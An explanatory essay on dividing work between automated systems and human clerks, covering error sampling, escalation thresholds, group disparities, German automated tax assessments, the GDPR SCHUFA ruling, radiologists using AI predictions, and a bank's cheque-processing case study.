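The clerks' answers can also lower the machine's confidence in a kind of invoice, but only if the clerks still see some invoices of that kind. The machine may also start treating too many ordinary invoices as exceptions, because exceptions make up 65% of its new training examples but less than 5% of the invoices it processes.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. If the office escalates one in ten invoices of some kind, each escalated invoice can count as ten. This fails for a kind that the office never escalates, because there are no invoices to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual corrections assume every case has some chance of getting a label, and that this is rarely reasonable. Defendants whom every judge would jail never appear among those with known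 outcomes. Similarly, if the machine always gives the fraudster's copied invoice a confidence of 0.99, no such invoice reaches a clerk.

A firm that trains its machine on records from before automation has a different problem. Suppose clerks used to investigate certain suppliers because they had heard rumours about them. The records show which invoices they investigated but not the rumours, so a model will overestimate the risk of similar invoices from suppliers in good standing. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors makes predictions inaccurate and evaluations misleading. A machine that sorts by recorded fields avoids this problem because the office knows why it escalated each invoice. But if the machine uses a fixed threshold, the invoices above it never get a label.

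### A steady escalation rate

Companies nevertheless use escalation rates as evidence of quality. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026) reports that from February 2025 to April 2026, customer service agents on the company's platform passed a steady 32% of their conversations to people and solved seven in ten chats without human help. The agents' chat volume grew about 170-fold over the same period. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index Second Edition* treats the steady rate as proof that agents can grow "without degrading the customer experience".

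A steady escalation rate doesn't show that agents are answering correctly. If they close 68 of every 100 chats, the rate is 32% whether they give wrong answers in two of those 68 chats or in 14. At Taobao, the chats that the agent finished alone lowered ratings most. According to Salesforce, the average agent's range of skills tripled during 2025, so a steady rate could mean that agents coped well with harder requests or that they failed to notice which ones were too hard.

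Salesforce also found that service organisations report a bigger improvement in customer satisfaction than in any other measure after introducing agents. But these are the organisations' own reports, and they don't separate the chats that agents closed from those that people took over. The data also cover only firms that had agents running in every month of the period. Fitkin, in *How We Decide When an Agent Hands Off to a Human*, calls these the rollouts that survived. Fitkin's consultancy sells such systems, but the point is sound, since a firm that switched its agent off after a bad month would not be in the figures.

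### Checking a random sample

The invoice office can estimate its errors by picking automated cases at random and having clerks check them in full. Suppose it checks 400 of the day's 9,600 automated invoices and finds 8 wrong payments. The estimated error rate is 8/400, or 2%, which means about 192 wrong payments that day.

Another 400 invoices would probably have given a somewhat different number. For an observed rate r and n checks, the usual 95% range is

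r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

Here that is 2% ± 1.4 points, or about 0.6% to 3.4%, so the machine made between about 60 and 325 wrong payments. The formula is rough when a sample contains so few errors, and a more exact method gives about 0.9% to 3.9%.

The sample also tests the machine's calibration. If the machine's estimates add up to 96 expected errors, or 1%, the sample suggests that the machine is overconfident but doesn't establish it, because 1% lies inside the range. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many checks. With 1,600 checks and 32 errors, the range would narrow to 1.3% to 2.7%, and the office could be fairly sure that the machine is overconfident.

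Even if 300 random checks find no errors, the error rate could still be about 1%, or 96 wrong payments a day. At that rate, 300 such checks would find no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Checking 400 invoices takes 40 hours and costs $1,600, as much as handling all the exceptions. The office could check 80 a day instead and have 400 after five days. The range would be about the same, because it depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on how many invoices they represent. But a new fault might go unnoticed for most of a week.

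Random checks usually miss rare, expensive errors. If one automated invoice in 5,000 causes a huge loss, a sample of 400 has only an 8% chance of including one. The office needs other ways to look for those errors, such as paying clerks to invent invoices that the machine would get wrong. But unlike a targeted search, a random sample gives every automated invoice the same known chance of being labeled, here one in 24, which the statisticians' corrections require.

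### Complaints, appeals and reversals

Firms usually hear about some errors without looking for them, and these reports are cheap. Each source leaves out particular people or errors.

| Source | Who or what reveals the error | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and appeals | Someone who lost by the decision | People who gained, didn't notice or gave up |
| Repeat contacts | A customer with the same problem | Customers who went elsewhere |
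| Later reversals | A returned payment or a supplier's monthly statement | Recent errors, and those on which both sides' books agree |
| Audit sample | A clerk's full check | Most rare errors, and any that the clerk can't recognise |

Suppose 120 of the 192 wrong payments were too high and 72 too low. If 50 of the underpaid suppliers complain and five of the overpaid ones report the error, the office hears of 55 errors and might put its error rate at 0.6%. Because 50 of those 55 are underpayments, a machine retrained on these reports would learn to pay more readily, although most of its errors were already overpayments.

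Appeals have the same limits in content moderation, since the author of a harmful post won't complain that it is still up.

### When the errors fall on one group

A much higher error rate among some suppliers is possible even when the average is 2%. Suppose 9,000 of the automated invoices come from established suppliers and the machine gets 1% of them wrong, while 600 come from small foreign firms and it gets 17% of those wrong. That makes 90 + 102 = 192 errors, the same total as before. A random sample of 400 would include only about 25 invoices from the foreign firms, about four of them wrong, which is too few for a good estimate. If the office instead checks 200 from each group, it should find about 34 errors among the foreign firms, and it can weight each group's rate by its size to estimate the overall rate.

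A confidence threshold can widen gaps in error rates between groups. Suppose the machine handles 1,000 invoices from each of two groups and gets 60 wrong in one and 200 in the other. The office then escalates the 100 invoices in each group with the lowest confidence scores.

| | Wrong before escalation | Wrong invoices escalated | Wrong among the 900 automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 (6.0%) | 50 | 10 (1.1%) |
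| Group B | 200 (20.0%) | 10 | 190 (21.1%) |
| Both | 260 (13.0%) | 60 | 200 (11.1%) |

Escalation helps on average and nearly eliminates errors in group A. The error rate in group B rises because the machine is mostly confident when it is wrong about that group, so most of its errors never reach the clerks. In 2021 Jones and colleagues reported this pattern in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. On five collections of images and texts, letting a model decline its least certain cases raised average accuracy but tended to widen existing gaps between groups, and accuracy in some groups fell. When they first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, declining cases helped all the groups.

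The checks can also be less accurate for some groups. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites a study of standard chest X-ray collections in which the labels were least reliable for the oldest patients. If the clerks who check the sample often misread foreign invoices, the office will misjudge the error rate for the suppliers it is worried about. A bad rule can also affect one group in particular, as Michigan's wage averaging did with people who had just lost their jobs.

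### German tax assessments

German tax law has provided for all of these needs since 2017. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, a tax office may assess a return entirely by machine if nothing about the case calls for an official. According to Legal 500, a guide to law firms and national law, an automated assessment has full legal effect and taxpayers can appeal it like any other.

A program first screens the return for risks, such as a kind of income that the taxpayer has never declared before or a figure far from last year's. If it finds none, the taxpayer gets an assessment that no official has seen. Otherwise an official looks into the points that the program has flagged, and generally only those. Section 88(5) sets minimum requirements for such a system:

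- officials must fully check a sufficient number of returns chosen at random
- officials must examine the returns that the system singles out
- officials must be able to pick returns for a full check themselves
- the authorities must regularly review whether the system is meeting its objectives

The authorities must keep the details of the screening rules secret if publishing them could endanger consistent and lawful taxation, so outsiders can't easily judge the rules. That makes the random checks more important.

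Section 150(7) adds a field to the return where taxpayers can give information that they think an official needs to consider. If they fill it in, an official has to deal with the case. If the invoice office had used such a field, the supplier whose lorry arrived when the warehouse was closed could have explained the delay in a sentence. The field works only for people who realise their case is unusual, and someone who expects to gain from a mistake will leave it empty.

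In practice the random checks have been the weak part. Auditors in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate examined 488 income tax assessments that officials were supposed to have checked in full after random selection. According to Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), 293 of them (60%) had faults. The auditors counted failures to look into the facts as faults, so fewer than 60% of the tax bills may have been wrong. Officials had looked into the facts in only one case in five, and had skipped simple checks, such as the distance to work, even when a claim looked doubtful. The auditors saw no difference in thoroughness between these cases and ordinary flagged ones.

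The errors also mostly favored taxpayers. The officials had undercharged them by more than €184,000 and overcharged them by almost €9,000. Taxpayers have reason to object only to being overcharged, so even if all of them had appealed, they would have uncovered less than 5% of the total error.

The state tax authority replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it trained them, and that they were now correcting more returns. It had also cut the random share from 3% to 2%, the level in other states. With more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, 2% is still about 26,000 checks, far more than it needs for a precise estimate of the error rate. But if officials recognise only half of the errors, a true rate of 2% will look like 1% however many returns they check.

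Bavaria's auditors still wanted much better handling of the random cases, according to ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2023). They also wanted written standards for a full check, under which officials would examine every amount, however small, ask for receipts, record their reasoning, and not accept a claim just because it seems plausible. The Bavarian finance ministry had declined to set up quality teams because there was no evidence from other states that such teams helped. The auditors answered that only one state had them, so nobody could have expected such evidence.

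The invoice office could measure how much its checkers miss by having two clerks check the same 400 invoices separately. If one finds eight errors, the other finds nine, and six are on both lists, the total is probably about 8 × 9 / 6 = 12. The error rate would then be about 3%, not the 2% that the first clerk found. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both clerks to spot.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

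The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds requirements for automated decisions about people. Its Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, reads the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. German tax assessments would come under the exception for decisions authorised by law.

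The ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her her score and a general outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused loans to people with low scores in almost all cases.

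The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how the score was calculated. The case involved two companies, but the reasoning seems relevant to a single firm whose clerks approve whatever a score recommends. If the score has effectively settled the outcome, adding a person at the last step may not take the decision outside Article 22.

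Where an exception applies, people must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Like any appeal, these rights help only those who use them. But the court also held that a law authorising automated decisions must oblige the organisation to minimise the risk of errors, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. The court did not prescribe random checks, but an organisation must be able to show that it follows the GDPR's general principles, including accuracy. It would struggle to do so if it had checked only the cases people complained about.

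## When dividing by case does better than dividing by step

The audit gives the invoice office the number of wrong payments, the last figure it needs to compare the two divisions. If the office divides the work by step, clerks approve all 10,000 invoices, which takes 333 hours a day and costs $13,333. If it divides the work by case, clerks spend 40 hours on the 400 exceptions and another 40 checking a random 400 of the other 9,600, which costs $3,200. Dividing by case therefore saves $10,133 a day in wages.

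The machine gets 192 of the 9,600 invoices wrong. Suppose that clerks who approved every invoice would catch three in four of these errors, stopping 144 wrong payments and missing 48. If nobody approves the invoices, all 192 wrong payments go out, and the audit finds only about eight of them. The $10,133 saved in wages covers the 144 extra wrong payments as long as each one costs less than about $70.

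| Cost of a wrong payment | Daily cost, divided by step | Daily cost, divided by case |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $15,300 | $10,900 |
| $70 | $16,700 | $16,600 |
| $100 | $18,100 | $22,400 |
| $4,000 | $205,300 | $771,200 |

These figures assume that clerks get the 400 exceptions right under both divisions. This favors the division by step, which gives an exception two minutes instead of six. If clerks spent six minutes on exceptions there too, approval would take 360 hours and the break-even cost would rise to about $78.

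The break-even cost also depends on the machine's error rate, which the office knows only roughly. After one day's audit, the rate could be from 0.9% to 3.9%, which puts the break-even cost between $156 and $36. If a wrong payment costs $40, the office can't yet be sure that dividing by case is cheaper. If the measured rate is still 2% after four days of audits, the range for the break-even cost narrows to between $52 and $108, and dividing by case is a fairly safe choice.

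The weakest number is the share of errors that clerks catch, three in four. If they caught every error, the break-even cost would be $53, and if they caught only one in four, it would be $211. The office could measure the share by slipping invoices with known errors into the pile that clerks approve.

### Radiologists with and without an AI's prediction

Having a person approve a machine's answers is worthwhile only if the person, after seeing the answer, decides better than the machine would alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI system's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test,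 so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average, and the radiologists took 4% longer. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought their estimates 4% closer to the experts' opinion.

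The average effect of the predictions was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with a prediction when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. Predictions also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but those who had been confident, often rightly, that nothing was wrong did worse with them.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own, and they treated it as independent although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put the odds of disease at 1 to 4, or 20%. The AI reports a raised probability because of the same shadow. A radiologist who counts this as new evidence that triples the odds arrives at 3 to 4, or 43%. If the AI's report is based only on the shadow,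 the probability should still be 20%.

Given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time, the researchers then calculated who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They found that most patients should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. When the AI is confident that a condition is absent, its prediction helps the radiologist, but the AI does even better alone and takes no human time. When the AI is unsure, a radiologist does better than the AI, and does best without seeing its prediction.

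This is a division by case with the unusual condition that the person who receives an exception should not see the machine's guess. A clerk who takes over an invoice might likewise do better to decide before learning what the machine would have done.

The study did not test the proposed division on patients. Its calculation also treats each condition separately, but a radiologist who must still examine an X-ray for one condition saves little time when the AI has settled another. The AI system dates from 2019, and a better one could safely handle more cases alone. The result also depends on the mistakes radiologists make when combining their own reading with the AI's. If they learned to do this properly, many more patients should go to a radiologist who uses AI.

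About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI predictions, but a later analysis of the same data by Yu and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably indicated which ones would. A hospital therefore can't solve the problem by giving AI only to its weaker radiologists.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since called more broadly for clearly separate roles for radiologists and AI, in an editorial described in Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025). Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports their view that adding AI to radiologists' work doesn't always bring the expected improvements. The editorial interprets existing evidence and doesn't report a new trial.

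### One reader or two for a mammogram

Breast screening provides evidence from real patients. In Sweden, two radiologists usually read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to this double reading or to screening with AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan, and the AI also helped them find cancers.

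Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared the rates of interval cancers in the two groups. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. HealthDay (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 women against 93. The researchers set out to show that screening with AI was no worse, and they succeeded. The difference of 11 women is too small to show that it was better on this measure.

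Other results did favour AI. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and wrongly recalled 1.5% of healthy women in both groups, according to Epocrates. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* cites earlier results from the trial, in which radiologists did 44% less reading with AI and screening detected 29% more cancers.

Interval cancers are an unusually good measure of unseen errors. A missed tumour that keeps growing is usually discovered even if nobody rechecks the scan, so the researchers could count errors among scans with one reader as well as those with two. The invoice office has no measure as reliable, because an overpaid supplier may never write in.

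But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't support leaving low-risk scans to the AI alone. If double reading means two readings per scan, 44% less work leaves about 1.1 readings per scan, so roughly one scan in eight had a second reader. The trial doesn't quite support Epocrates's conclusion that single reading with AI may be a viable alternative to double reading, because the riskiest scans still had two readers. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans and how much from the AI's help in reading them.

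### Passing rare problems upward

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, gives a general explanation of why an organisation might send only its exceptions to its best people. When a firm cannot easily match each problem with someone who knows the answer, it does well to have its production workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones to specialists.

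Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version of this model to study AI. A worker tries each problem first and asks an expert if it proves too hard. Each question takes up some of the expert's time, even if the expert doesn't know the answer either. If workers can solve a share z of problems, and a question takes a fraction h of the time that a worker spends on a problem, one expert can support

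n = 1/(h × (1 − z)) workers.

Suppose workers can solve 80% of problems, an expert can solve 95%, and answering a worker's question takes the expert a tenth as long as attempting a problem. One expert can then support 50 workers, and together they solve 47.5 problems for every 50 the workers attempt. If all 51 worked separately, they would solve about 41 in the same time. The 16% gain comes from sparing the expert the easy problems. In 1924 Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions" (quoted in Ide and Talamàs).

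The model assumes that workers always know when they have failed, but machines get this wrong. If the workers noticed only half of their failures, the expert could support 100 of them, but the gain would fall from 16% to about 8%, even if a wrong answer did no more harm than no answer.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge. If the AI knows about as much as the people who used to be workers, it takes over routine work, and the best human experts switch to helping it with hard problems, as in the invoice office. The least knowledgeable people are worse off, because they compete with the AI and get help from weaker experts.

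If the AI knows as much as the former experts, people can pass exceptions to it rather than the other way around. The least knowledgeable people gain because they can take hard problems to a cheap AI, and the most knowledgeable gain by using AI for routine work. Some people in between lose their role as experts and return to routine work.

The model also covers AI that can only advise. Total output is then lower than with AI that can finish problems itself, but the least knowledgeable people gain the most, because the AI helps them without competing for their work. The finding about output gives limited support for dividing by case, since in the model an AI agent is a perfect substitute for a person with the same knowledge, even at recognising the problems it can't solve.

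No firm in the model uses AI at both levels, because an AI expert could solve only the problems that the AI worker had already solved. A firm should therefore expect little benefit from sending one agent's exceptions to another copy of the same agent, unless the second copy has more information. Shaikh's small model benefited from a larger one's help because the larger one could solve problems that the small one could not.

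The model also ranks everyone on a single scale of knowledge, but a clerk and a machine may each know things that the other doesn't. *The Turing Valley* (2024) extends the model to two kinds of knowledge, with AI ahead in one and people in the other. An organisation that combines them can sometimes solve problems that neither could solve alone. Handling an imported machine part might take both the AI's knowledge of customs codes and a clerk's memory that the buyer sent half the order back. Such gains can be hard to realise. In the radiology study, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a perfect combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates would have been more accurate than 86%. But the radiologists who saw the AI's predictions did no better on average than those who didn't.

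### Two floors of a bank

Work also differs in how easily a firm can cut it into steps. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied two departments of a large American bank, which they call Cabot Bank. Both departments introduced the same technology in the mid-1990s. Cameras photographed each cheque so that any authorised employee could see it on a screen, and software read the amounts. The deposit department downstairs handled 2.8 million cheques a day. About 3% of them needed individual attention and went upstairs to the exceptions department.

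Downstairs, one operator used to remove the staples from a bundle of cheques, key in the amounts, add them up and look for the error if the total didn't match the deposit slip. Splitting the job was probably too slow when paper had to move between people. With images, the bank could have some employees only prepare cheques for the machine, others only key in amounts, and others only trace mismatched totals. The number of workers per million cheques fell from 67 to 53.

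The bank then sorted cheques by case within the reading step. In 1999 the software read the amounts on about 57% of them. The rest went to fast keyers, who looked only at the amount in figures. If they were unsure, they passed the image to a slower keyer, who compared the figures with the amount in words. The software sometimes misread an amount and sometimes rejected a legible one. Misreadings cost more than rejections because someone had to correct them later, so the bank adjusted the software to minimise the total cost, much as Chow had recommended. The bank could also detect misreadings without relying on the software's confidence, because a misread cheque usually made the bundle's total differ from the one on the deposit slip.

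Upstairs, the bank had divided exceptions by type. Some clerks handled overdrafts, others handled orders to stop a payment, and others checked signatures on large cheques. A customer short of money might write several cheques and then ask the bank to stop them. Each cheque could reach both an overdraft clerk and a stop-payment clerk, and a large one could also reach a signature clerk. Each clerk searched for the same piece of paper without knowing all the facts. The customer might pay both a stop-payment fee and an overdraft fee, the second by mistake, and nobody in the department could sort it out.

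Clerks told managers that one person should handle all the exceptions on a customer's account. A clerk who saw the stop-payment order would then expect the mistaken overdraft. The bank made this change before the imaging system arrived:

| | Staff for 65,000 exceptions a day | Exceptions per person a day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change, 1994 | 650 | 100 |
| After regrouping by account, end of 1995 | 530 | 123 |
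| A year after imaging began, end of 1996 | 470 | 138 |

Regrouping the work therefore accounted for 120 of the 180 jobs saved, or two thirds. Each clerk needed 80 hours of training to handle every type of exception. For 530 people that is 42,400 hours. The 120 jobs saved would make up for that time in about 44 working days.

Staff fell by 28%, but on these figures the hourly wage bill fell by only about 8%. Average pay upstairs rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour, adjusted for inflation, as the bank gave clerks broader jobs. High-school graduates had held almost all of the lost jobs, though turnover was high enough for the bank to cut the jobs without layoffs.

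*Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), the Boston Fed's shorter account of the study, argues that managers combine tasks when doing one helps with another. A worker learns nothing about the amount on a cheque by removing a staple, whereas a clerk who handles a stop-payment order learns a good deal about the overdraft that follows. The explanation fits, but managers upstairs also wanted to make the jobs more interesting, and the bank followed its equipment supplier's template downstairs. The study covers one bank, relies on that bank's productivity figures and gives no error rates. Some other banks still divided exceptions by type after they introduced imaging.

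### Choosing a division and combining the two

Dividing by case works better than dividing by step when errors do little harm or are soon noticed. It also works better when cases take longer to understand than to decide, because if several people each handle one step, each has to understand the case from scratch. The Taobao workers who took over chats from the agent had to do this too, so dividing by case loses much of its advantage if cases often change hands midway.

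Dividing by step is better when a mistake is very serious or impossible to undo, as long as the person approving the step catches mistakes. It is also better when the machine does one stage well but can finish few cases, or when people know something about every case that the machine doesn't, as the radiologists did when they had the clinical history.

A firm can also give riskier cases more human work, as the Swedish trial did. Suppose the invoice office can pay an invoice at once, have a clerk approve it in two minutes for $1.33, or have a clerk handle it in full for $4. Approval catches three in four errors, full handling catches them all, and each missed error costs $40.

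| Chance that the machine is wrong | Expected cost if the machine pays | With a two-minute approval | With full handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.40 | $1.43 | $4.00 |
| 10% | $4.00 | $2.33 | $4.00 |
| 40% | $16.00 | $5.33 | $4.00 |

The machine should pay an invoice alone if its chance of being wrong is below about 4.4%. A clerk should approve the invoice if the chance is between 4.4% and 27%, and handle it in full above that. When the only choices were paying alone and full handling, the dividing line was 10%. Adding the short approval therefore means clerks look at more invoices but spend six minutes on fewer of them. If an error costs $4,000, clerks should handle an invoice in full when the chance of an error is above about 0.27%.

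Clerks would give two-minute approvals to the invoices on which the machine is moderately unsure, but uncertain predictions were the ones that misled the radiologists. The office should therefore measure how many errors clerks catch in this middle group, not among all invoices. It could also have the clerks decide before they see the machine's answer, although that would probably take longer than two minutes.

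Cabot Bank's regrouping would help with invoices that need a person at more than one step. If one clerk handles every question about a supplier, that clerk can connect an unreadable name with an unfamiliar bank account. The arrangement works badly when a large supplier changes its invoice layout and all of its invoices go to one clerk. The office would then have to divide them among several clerks, but could still send any change of bank account to the clerk who knows the supplier.
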